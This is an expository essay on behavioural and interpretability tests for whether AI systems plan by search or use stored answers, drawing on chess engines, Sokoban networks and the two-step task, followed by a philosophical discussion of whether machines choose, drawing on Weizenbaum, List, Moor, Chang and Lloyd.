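A slower copy of Deep Blue with the same evaluation function might well have kept the pawn that Deep Blue offered Kasparov in 1996. Its search would have reached the loss of the pawn but run out of time before reaching the moves that win it back. The move therefore looked like a human sacrifice partly because the hardware was fast. But even with perfect pruning, a machine has to be thirty times faster to search two plies deeper.

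This suggests a simple behavioural test, which is to vary the time a system has and see whether its choices change. If a program gives up a pawn after a minute's calculation but never after a second's, the extra calculation probably affected the decision. An engine that looks up its answer will make the same move however long it has.

### Chess without explicit search

A stored policy is fast because the computation was done earlier. Carvalho and colleagues note that a system that can run a model of the world forward can answer almost any question about the future, given enough time, while stored answers are quick to use but cover only certain questions. Nobody could store a separate answer for every chess position, but a neural network might learn from a large number of answers and generalise to new positions.

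Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that does search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the highest, without examining the moves that could follow.

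In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The table compares it with engines whose networks the researchers ran both with and without their usual search. The table's ratings come from a tournament among the engines, so only the differences between them are meaningful.

| Engine | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
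|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | – | 95.4% | – |
| AlphaZero (value network) | 1992 | 2470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero (value network) | 2418 | 2858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | – | 2711 | – | 99.8% |

Search added more than 400 rating points to both engines that could play with or without it. But the network that played without search solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, so success on hard puzzles is poor evidence that a program searches. Memorisation does not explain the network's result, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

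The network compares about thirty moves before it plays one, so it is not strictly a stored policy. One could fairly call this a one-ply search with an unusually good evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to output a move directly. These solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for small networks that scored every move, although the difference seems to come mostly from the number of training examples each kind had.

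One of the network's faults hints that it does not search. In completely winning positions, it sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves but started a different mate in five. The training data gave every forced mate the same score of 100%, and the network had no memory of the plan it had been following. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all looked certain to win. The fault is only a hint, because an engine that searches can also delay a win if its evaluation scores slow and quick mates equally.

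Later work used unfamiliar positions as a more direct test. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to output a move directly. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third out of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. More than 99% of its moves in Chess960 were still legal.

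On Lichess, where many of its opponents were people, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on patterns and memorised openings, which are less useful when the pieces are shuffled, while Stockfish calculates in the same way wherever the pieces start. If so, a loss of strength in unfamiliar positions is a sign of stored answers, but the test can detect that loss only against an opponent that searches, because people play worse in those positions too.

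They also tried a game called Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture everything. The network came last, although it won 76 of 250 games as Black, presumably because capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too. Standard Stockfish cannot play Horde, so the researchers had to use a version with the new objective built in. Search adapts to a change only if its rules or its evaluation include that change.

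### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that runs no search program might still have learned to look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network in Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, without the search that normally runs alongside it. The study uses 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In a typical puzzle, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and a rook then delivers checkmate.

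They found three kinds of evidence. First, they replaced the network's internal activity at one square with activity from a slightly different position. Doing this at the square where the rook would land two plies later did unusual damage. The average effect would cut a 50% probability of the right first move to about 13%. Second, one component of the network carried information from that future square back to the square of the first move. Removing this connection, one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Third, a simple probe could read the player's move after next from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

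These experiments followed one line of play per puzzle, whereas search involves comparing alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of such comparison. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven plies ahead, though traces of the furthest moves were faint. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced the computations behind several candidate moves in another Leela network and found that they ran largely in parallel, whereas an ordinary search program usually examines lines one after another.

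The network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, a queen move gave immediate checkmate, but the network ranked it second, with a probability of 28.8% against 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced this ranking to the network giving too much weight to a defensive consideration.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of similar failures. They worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at some middle layer but not at the final one. It still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described. Most of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered its activity to weaken its preference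 for safe moves, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

So a puzzle test can mislead in both directions. Ruoss and colleagues' network can solve hard puzzles without any explicit search, while Leela can fail a puzzle even after looking far enough ahead to solve it.

### Three behavioural signs of planning

Before anyone had looked inside such networks, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) proposed in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* to judge planning by its effects, regardless of mechanism. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that copies a planner almost perfectly. They argued that a system that plans should cope with unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to compute.

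They tested this mainly on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Their network learned from reward alone and had no built-in model of the game, but it could repeat its internal computation several times before each move.

- **Unfamiliar combinations.** The network solved 99% of new levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% when there were seven.
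- **Little data.** After training on just 10,000 levels, it did only 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had practised. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points.
- **Thinking time.** The researchers made the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler network did not improve.

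The third sign, improvement with extra time, is the most informative. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network does well in unfamiliar positions, although it needed billions of examples. It cannot use extra time, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each move. But a system could also improve with time by averaging out errors in a single estimate, so the gain shows that repeated computation helps, but not whether that computation compares alternatives.

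Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design to find out. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, several at a time. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network often replaced it with a longer one. The routes became more accurate when the network had to wait.

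Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built levels with a short path and a long one, and altered the network's activity so that it represented the long path. The player took the long path in at least 90% of cases, compared with about 30% when the alterations were random. Similar changes to a box's route worked 56% to 81% of the time, depending on the layer. They also examined copies of the network saved throughout early training, and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well. This is good evidence that benefiting from extra thinking time is a sign of planning, at least in this network.

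Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another copy. Certain parts of the network's memory stand for pushing a box in a particular direction, and high activity at a square means that a box there will go that way. The procedure resembles search fairly closely:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and target.
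2. Learned connections extend each path by one square at a time, and turn it if it cannot go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases its last steps, so that an alternative can take over.
4. Where paths conflict, the one with the strongest activity suppresses the others.

The success rate fell by 57.6% when the researchers wiped the stored activity in the 59 parts of memory that hold paths, and by 10.5% when they wiped the other 37 parts. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards. Using what they had learned about how it works, the researchers strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level.

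Training stored a method for constructing answers in this network, which constructs an answer only when given a level to solve. A sharp distinction between search and stored answers therefore fits Deep Blue and a table of moves better than it fits trained networks. Some systems also turn search into stored answers. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Leela's network learns to predict which moves its search will spend most time on, and the improved network then guides further search.

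### The two-step task

Psychologists face the same problem with people and animals, who may plan an action or repeat one that was rewarded before. A devaluation experiment can distinguish planning from repetition, but it usually provides one decisive test per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that provides evidence on every trial.

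A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while B usually leads to *b*. In either state the person makes another choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

The revealing trials are those on which something unusual happens. Suppose somebody chooses A, ends up in *b*, and gets a reward. Someone who acts from habit will tend to choose A again, because A has just paid off. A planner will be more inclined to choose B, since B is the usual way to reach *b*. If both states were worth 0.5 beforehand and the reward raises $V(b)$ to 0.6, then for the planner

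$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53, \qquad Q(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57.$$

The four kinds of trial give the following predictions about the next choice at the first step:

| Previous trial | Habit | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual state, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual state, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual state, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual state, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

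Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflected both patterns. Many researchers have since used the task, including some who study mental illness. *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, for example, uses versions of it to measure planning in five groups of people.

But simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* showed that planning brings almost no benefit in the original task, and Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) found the same in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. Their simulated planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and their habit-based program on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. A person who can plan might therefore reasonably not do so in this task.

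### A habit that produces the planner's pattern

Animals are even less likely to make an effort for such a small gain, so Akam and colleagues simplified the task. The first choice now led to its usual state 80% of the time, and there was no second choice. One state gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swapped from time to time. Planning now helped, with the planner earning a reward on 64.9% of trials and the habit-based program on 59.4%.

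However, the simple habit program now also seemed to take account of which state it had reached. When it had recently learned which option was better, it usually chose that option, so it tended to reach either the usual state with a reward or the unusual state without one. It would have repeated its choice anyway, because it already valued the option highly, but a standard analysis attributed the repetition to planning. Akam and colleagues confirmed that correcting for whether the choice was good to begin with removes this false appearance of planning.

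The correction does not work against a richer habit. Akam and colleagues simulated a program that treats the last trial's outcome as a cue and learns by trial and error which option to choose after each cue. There are only four cues, and the program can settle on a fixed response to each:

| What happened last time | Choose next |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| Reward in *b* | B |
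| No reward in *b* | A |

These four rules reproduce every entry in the planner's column. For example, if the program chose A, landed in *b* and got a reward, it switches to B, although it has no information about where B leads. A second program estimated which state was currently better, then made a fixed choice based on that estimate. It also behaved much like a planner. Both programs earned more than the simple habit, so an animal with plenty of practice would have a reason to learn such rules.

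One remedy is to change where the options lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which A and B occasionally swap their usual destinations. The rule "after a reward in *a*, choose A" is then wrong about half the time, while a planner can update its model and keep planning. A more complex habit that also used the last few destinations as cues could presumably handle the swaps, but it would need more rules and enough experience of swaps to learn them.

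Another remedy is to test people before they can form a habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment in which Gläscher and colleagues taught people where the first choices led, and only then told them what the final states were worth. No choice had yet earned anything, so people had to combine the two pieces of information to make sensible first choices. The influence of planning then declined fairly quickly as they gained experience. An AI system's first response to a new situation is likewise the most informative, provided the situation is new to the system. That is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet.

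A system can also combine both methods by design. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated characters a memory of habits, drawn from a list of 571, and a language model that predicts the results of possible actions. Each character takes the action with the highest weighted sum of habit strength and predicted value. If a character makes coffee, an observer cannot tell from the act alone whether habit or predicted value was responsible.

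### What a result reveals about how it came about

Sometimes one has only a finished result to study and cannot run an experiment. Two mathematical results from 2026 show how much one can infer from a result about the process that produced it.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as three polynomials in three variables. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can undo such a map if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches space, is the same non-zero number everywhere. By July 2026, work with Anthropic's AI model Fable had produced a counterexample in three dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force, that is, by trying candidates without guidance.

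Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Three polynomials of degree five in three variables have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{80}$ candidates. A machine testing a billion every second would have covered a negligible fraction of them in the lifetime of the universe.

The other result concerns elliptic curves, which are defined by equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. The rank of such a curve measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reported that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. Choosing $a$ and $b$ at random would be hopeless here too, since known curves of very high rank have coefficients dozens of digits long. The searches instead used a technique that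 the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which directs the search towards families of curves where high ranks are more likely.

The people involved reported that search produced the record curves, so nobody needs to infer it. Without those reports, someone looking at the new curves could have correctly ruled out brute force but wrongly concluded that there had been no search. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, with 100 options at each. Blind search would face $10^{40}$ combinations, but a good guide that narrowed each step to three options would leave about 3.5 billion, which Deep Blue could have searched in 35 seconds at its usual speed.

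Tao's observation is therefore strong evidence that the model didn't find the Jacobian counterexample by blind search, but almost no evidence against guided search. The model might have derived the polynomials step by step, or tried many well-chosen candidates and discarded the failures. A record of its attempts would help show which it did, as would running the same model again with much less time.

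## Calculating an answer and making a choice

Some people deny that a program chooses anything, even when its records show that it compared many options and kept the best. The best known of them is Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program, while choice comes from judgment, which can take in emotions and other things that mathematics leaves out.

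Weizenbaum argued that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. This was an ethical conclusion, not simply a claim that computers were too weak to choose. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) notes that he was willing to think of a computer as "a kind of animal". He also accepted that computers could make judicial decisions, some of them correct, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In a sympathetic review, *Wisdom and Machines*, Angus (1979) objected that Weizenbaum's book dwells on the defects of calculation and leaves judgment undefined. Without a definition of judgment, nobody can test whether a machine has it.

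### The argument step by step

One way to fill this gap is to say that judgment includes assessing the standard one judges by. This gives the following argument:

1. A given standard and a given procedure fix whatever a machine outputs.
2. A system chooses only if it can assess the standard by which it compares its options.
3. Nothing in a machine can assess its standard.
4. So a machine calculates but does not choose.

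Suppose a court uses a program that recommends the sentence with the lowest predicted chance of reoffending. The program can only work out which sentence that is, whereas a judge can ask whether preventing reoffending should matter most in this case, for example if the offender is dying.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. Step 1 makes the argument more persuasive, because many people think a system with a fixed output cannot choose.

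### Whether a fixed output rules out choice

Compatibilism is the view that people can choose freely even if earlier events determine everything that happens. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) reports that almost 60% of the philosophers in a recent survey described themselves as compatibilists. On this view, whether a choice is free depends on how the action comes about. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants because he prefers not to drink alcohol. His friends can predict the order, but he still chooses it. He takes a similar view of Martin Luther, who allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other". Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

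Making the output random would not help. Lloyd (2012) points out in *A Turing test for free will* that people usually toss a coin when they cannot decide themselves, and the toss then settles the matter for them.

List differs from some compatibilists in requiring that a chooser have real alternatives. He argues that a deterministic machine can have them at one level of description and not at another. Suppose a machine has four detailed internal states. State 1 always leads to state 3, in which it turns left, and state 2 always leads to state 4, in which it turns right. Someone who describes the machine in terms of beliefs and goals might use the same words, "deciding where to go", for states 1 and 2. Then

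$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{state 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{left} \mid \text{state 2}) = 0, \qquad 0 < P(\text{left} \mid \text{deciding}) < 1.$$

For List, the alternatives that matter are those at the level of beliefs and goals.

Even a tossed coin has alternatives of this kind, since it has two possible outcomes if one describes it only as "in the air". List's other two conditions must therefore be what separates a chooser from a coin. One is intentional agency, which means acting on beliefs and desires. The other is causal control, which means that those beliefs and desires make the difference to what the system does. Without the intention, the system would not have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances, it would act again. An experimenter can test for control by changing a system's goal and seeing whether its action changes, as it did when a programmer edited the fruit-fetching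 robot's utility table.

List nevertheless declines to say that a chess computer makes choices. He thinks people should attribute choice to a system only if doing so explains its behaviour better than an account without choice, and a chess computer can be described as a rule that turns each position into the next. This is less convincing for a strong engine, because nobody can apply such a rule without working out which move scores best. List concedes in a footnote that a rule that has to include the machine's objective function may still rely on the idea of choice. Dennett made much the same point about the chess programs of 1971. So by List's standard, there is a fair case that a chess engine chooses its moves, though not that it chooses to play for a win.

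### Deliberating about means and about ends

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He thought intelligence requires more than discipline, his word for perfect obedience to instructions, and he called the rest "initiative". In his view, a great many problems require finding something that meets a given condition, and the initiative he had in mind was for solving these, not for starting tasks that nobody had assigned. Besides searches by individuals, he described an evolutionary search for good combinations of genes and a cultural search by the human community as a whole.

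If Turing was right, a system may not need a separate faculty of judgment to be intelligent. But every search needs a standard of success. In evolution that standard is survival, which nobody chose. Turing's suggestion explains how a system might find options that meet a standard, but not how it could come to question the standard itself.

Aristotle thought that deliberation does not raise that question. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. The doctor takes that end as given and works backwards to something he can do at once, much as a geometer works out how to construct a figure. This is recognisably a search. Aristotle describes choice as a desire, formed by deliberation, for something in our power. On his account, a system with a fixed end could therefore choose if it desires something, and a chooser would not need to be able to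 assess its standard.

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai argued the opposite in his 1962 paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*. If the end is settled, finding the means is a technical problem. People need to deliberate because their ends compete. Aristotle's doctor might have a patient whom surgery would keep alive for another year, but in constant pain. The doctor then has to work out what would count as helping before looking for a way to help.

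Kolnai's view fits this case better, but many choices are different. Someone who compares two trains to work and takes the quieter one has chosen a train without asking whether to go to work at all. A more plausible requirement is only that she could reconsider going to work if she had a reason to, such as a call saying that her child is ill. This suggests that revising an end when given a good reason is an observable mark of choice in a system.

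To test for this, an experimenter would give a system a goal and then tell it something that bears on whether the goal is worth pursuing, not just how to reach it. In a comparison condition, the message would be equally long and insistent but contain no good reason. This comparison is important for language models because they tend to agree with their users. A model that drops its goal after either message is just being compliant. A model that drops it only for the good reason passes, though it might have learned from its training text which considerations people usually accept.

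### A draughts program that changed its evaluation

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied to Weizenbaum directly. In a narrow sense, Moor wrote, making a decision is just selecting something, as when a person takes any card in a card trick. In a broad sense it includes investigating the options and evaluating them first. His example of a machine that decides in the broad sense is Arthur Samuel's program for playing draughts (checkers). It looked a few moves ahead and scored each position $s$ by adding up features of the board $f_i(s)$, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$:

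$$V_w(s) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(s).$$

The program learned which features were important by playing many games, some against itself. It adjusted the weights and tried new features from a stockpile. It played poorly at first but eventually beat a champion.

Samuel's draughts program is a counterexample to the claim that nothing in a machine can assess its standard, at least if the standard is the one it uses to compare moves. The program replaced that standard when another worked better, but it had no way to evaluate whether winning at draughts was worth pursuing.

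Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by the "bases" of a computer's decisions. If he meant its internal workings, the fact that they differ from ours is not in itself an objection, just as a foreign doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than any of its members. If he meant the justifications the computer can offer, people can examine those. Justifications matter little in betting on horses, where a bettor's record shows how good he is, but much more in grading essays, where right and wrong answers are hard to tell apart. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted 75% of its recommendations.

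That is a good answer to Weizenbaum's "always and necessarily". But a justification shows why a system made a decision only if the system used that reasoning to make it. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules as its recommendations, while a language model can write a convincing justification for a decision it reached in some other way.

Moor's one limit was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, because computers are supposed to work for our ends. Prohibiting this would be pointless if no computer could ever do it.

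### Picking, choosing and hard choices

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing an option for a reason from picking one when nothing favours it over the others. For example, a shopper picks one of several identical tins of soup.

A machine can pick by tossing a coin. Talbott (1995), in *And the Word Became Mechanical*, quotes a recipe for giving computers free will that somebody posted in an online discussion of artificial intelligence. One part of the program lists possible actions, another evaluates them by its "value system", and a third tosses a coin to resolve ties. The program can edit its values in response to feedback from the world. Talbott scornfully complains that the recipe assumes something in the program can understand outcomes and apply values. But the recipe uses chance appropriately, because it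 tosses the coin only when there is no reason to prefer one option.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices are hard for a different reason. Suppose a person is torn between a career in law and one in philosophy, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, then a slightly higher salary in law should settle the matter, since for any utility function $u$,

$$u(\text{law}) = u(\text{phil.}) \ \text{ and } \ u(\text{law}^+) > u(\text{law}) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad u(\text{law}^+) > u(\text{phil.}),$$

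where law⁺ is the legal career with the raise. Often the raise does not settle it. Chang concludes that the careers are neither equal nor one better than the other, and calls them "on a par". Other philosophers say that such options are incomparable, or that the person doesn't know which is better.

A program can reproduce this pattern with two utility functions, but not with one. For example, it could score careers by pay and interest, once with a weight of 0.6 on pay and once with 0.4, and prefer one career to another only if it scores higher both times.

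| Career | Pay | Interest | Score with 0.6 on pay | Score with 0.4 on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Law with a raise | 8.5 | 4 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

Both scores favour law with the raise over law without it, but they disagree about law and philosophy, with or without the raise.

Chang also thinks that a person facing a hard choice can commit herself to one option, and that the commitment gives her a new reason for it. Someone who has committed herself to philosophy should then turn down the slightly better-paid legal career, while someone who has picked a tin of soup should gladly swap it for an identical tin and a small coin. An experimenter can look for this further mark of choice by offering a system a small bonus for switching after both kinds of decision. A system that sticks with whatever it has will refuse both times, but one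 that has committed itself should refuse only after the hard choice. Switching must be equally easy in both cases, or a difference in difficulty could explain the result.

### Reordered options and reworded questions

A system that selects an option for a reason should select the same one when the options appear in a different order. If it is only picking, the order may well affect which one it selects. Mazeika and colleagues account for this by asking about every pair of outcomes in both orders, so that a model that always names the first option will appear indifferent between the two.

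In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues let AI agents shop in a mock online marketplace and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favoured products in the top row, though they differed in which columns they favoured. They also responded to price and ratings in roughly the direction a human shopper would, so their purchases depended on a product's merits as well as its position.

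In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and language models moral dilemmas and varied whether "yes" meant acting or not acting. Most of the models tended to answer "no" in both versions, so their advice could change with the wording. The people did not show this bias. Comparisons between models with and without fine-tuning suggested that the bias came from training the models to be chatbots.

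A model whose advice flips in this way is not basing it solely on the merits of the two actions. But this does not show that the model never chooses, since people are also sensitive to order and framing in many situations. Both studies also used models that are no longer the latest. A more informative test would measure how large an advantage an option needs before its position stops mattering. If a tiny advantage is enough, the model is only using position to break ties, whereas position is outweighing quality if the model still buys the product in the top row when a clearly better one is below it.

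The mark is also easy to meet without choosing. A pocket calculator gives the same sum whichever number comes first.

### What can be "up to" a system

van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, approaches choice through the idea that some things are up to an agent. She takes this from the philosopher Helen Steward, who holds that agents settle matters that were open until they acted. An animal must eat, but it can settle when to eat, which way to go and how to grasp its food. Steward thinks that this is incompatible with universal determinism. Van Lier takes no position on that, and proposes to call a system an agent if things appear to be up to it.

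She describes this with a term from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, "indeterminate determinability". People who know someone well can roughly predict what he will do because he has a settled style, but he can always depart from it. His style depends on what kind of being he is, his surroundings and his personal history. The observable sign is therefore a stable pattern of behaviour, shaped by experience, with occasional departures that are not merely random.

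Van Lier applies this to the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system designs experiments and a robotic platform carries them out. The laboratory works independently, but within narrow limits and often in a predetermined way, so one could call it either autonomous or highly automated. She leaves open which description is right, both for the laboratory and for language models, and asks whether language models can choose not to respond.

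It is hard to tell whether a system chose to depart from its usual pattern or the departure just happened. A program that follows a rule 95% of the time and acts at random otherwise has a style and departs from it, but its actions are no more up to it than a coin toss is up to the coin. And List's choice of drink is up to him even if he never departs from his pattern. An experimenter would learn more by checking whether the system departs from its pattern when it has a reason to, which is again a test of how it responds to reasons.

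In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) deny that any of this could make an algorithm an agent. They argue that before an organism can follow rules of inference, it has to work out what is relevant and turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. They think all organisms can do this, even bacteria, because living things continually produce and maintain themselves. In a talk on the same theme, Jaeger called the process "beyond formalization" and concluded that cognition is not computational.

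This is a serious challenge to tests that give a system a list of options, because whoever wrote the list has already decided what matters. An experimenter could instead give a system a vague problem and see whether it notices something important that nobody mentioned. Language models often have to interpret vague requests, and sometimes do so well. Someone who agrees with Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the models are drawing on what people have already written about what matters. If so, no success on such a test would count against the theory, because it ties agency to how living things are organised and not to what they do. A blog review, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects that the theory's claim about computation relies on classical notions of computation, and explores how a computational account might still solve the problem of relevance.

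### Failing to predict one's own decision

Lloyd's test starts from a familiar experience, which is that people often do not know what they will decide until they have thought it through. He argues that this is unavoidable for any system that reasons, even a deterministic one, and that it explains why people feel free. The system asks itself four questions:

1. Am I a decider, meaning something that takes in the information needed for a decision, processes it and produces the decision?
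2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A system that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd says a system that answers yes to all four is lying.

The reason is a proof by contradiction. Give every decider a number, and suppose that a program $f$ can always work out within a time limit $T$ what decider $d$ will answer to a yes-or-no problem $k$ within the same limit. Then somebody could build a decider $g$ that uses $f$ to find out what decider $k$ would answer when given its own number, and says the opposite:

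$$g(k) = \text{NOT } f(k,k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g(g) = \text{NOT } f(g,g).$$

Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so $g$ also meets the limit. But then $f$ is wrong about what $g$ does when $g$ is given its own number. So no such $f$ exists, and any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decision.

The proof allows for shortcuts in particular cases. For example, Lloyd for years studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe and felt free to order anything, but his wife knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

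A thermostat fails the test because it cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system passes, because it can simulate other programs and has to allocate memory to itself. He admits that somebody could wire a trivial device to answer yes, yes, yes and no to any four questions. He accepts this because he intends the test for a system's private use, not for an examiner.

An examiner would do better to ask a system to predict its choice, let it choose, and compare the two. But failure to predict is poor evidence of choice, because a system that is only calculating can also be unable to predict its result. A chess engine cannot report its final move before it has finished searching, and a program that adds up a million numbers usually cannot give the total before it has added them. Lloyd's result explains why a chooser might feel free, but does not distinguish choosing from any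 other long computation.

### A program that searches over its own standards

Samuel's program revised how it evaluated positions in a game. A similar program could revise how it evaluates something that people care about. Suppose a program recommends jobs and scores each one by

$$V_w = w \times \text{pay} + (1 - w) \times \text{interest}.$$

The program also searches over $w$, and keeps the value that best predicts how satisfied earlier clients said they were after a year. If past clients rated their satisfaction at 5 out of 10 in law and 7 in philosophy, then $w = 0.25$ fits the figures above perfectly, since it gives law $2 + 3 = 5$ and philosophy $1 + 6 = 7$, and the program recommends philosophy. If later reports reverse the two ratings, the best value becomes 0.75 and the program recommends law.

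The table tries each mark on this program.

| Mark | Does the program meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Revises an end when given a reason | In part | It changes the importance of pay when reports from clients change, but cannot question whether satisfaction is the right aim |
| Stays committed after a hard choice | No, but a small addition would change this | With a single value of $w$, every close decision is a tie or a narrow win |
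| Gives the same answer when options are reordered | Yes, except perhaps in exact ties | The scores do not depend on the order |
| Cannot predict its decision beforehand | Yes | It has to run both searches first, but it lacks the model of itself that Lloyd also requires |
| Acts on its own goals (List) | Yes, but List would probably not call it a chooser | Changing $w$ changes the recommendation, but a simple description without choice explains it equally well |
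| Has a style from which it can depart (van Lier) | Only the style | Its history shapes its recommendations, but it departs from the pattern only when the data change |
| Works out what is relevant (Jaeger and colleagues) | No | The programmer decided that pay and interest matter, so it would never notice that clients hate commuting |

A short addition to the program would produce commitment. The program could keep every value of $w$ that fits the reports roughly equally well, say 0.4 and 0.6. If these values rank two jobs differently, it picks one job at random and discards the values that rank the other higher. If it picks philosophy, it keeps only 0.4, which gives philosophy 6.4 and law with a raise 5.8, so it does not switch. It would still swap one legal job for an otherwise identical one with better pay, so it would also pass the comparison with the tins of soup. Chang could fairly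 object that discarding a number is not committing oneself, but the test of commitment could not distinguish the two.

The program cannot question satisfaction as an aim. Questioning its aim is the only mark it clearly fails for a reason connected with choosing ends. A programmer could add a third search, over aims, but that search would need its own standard, and assessing that standard would take another search. This regress is the best support for the claim that a machine always has some standard it cannot assess.

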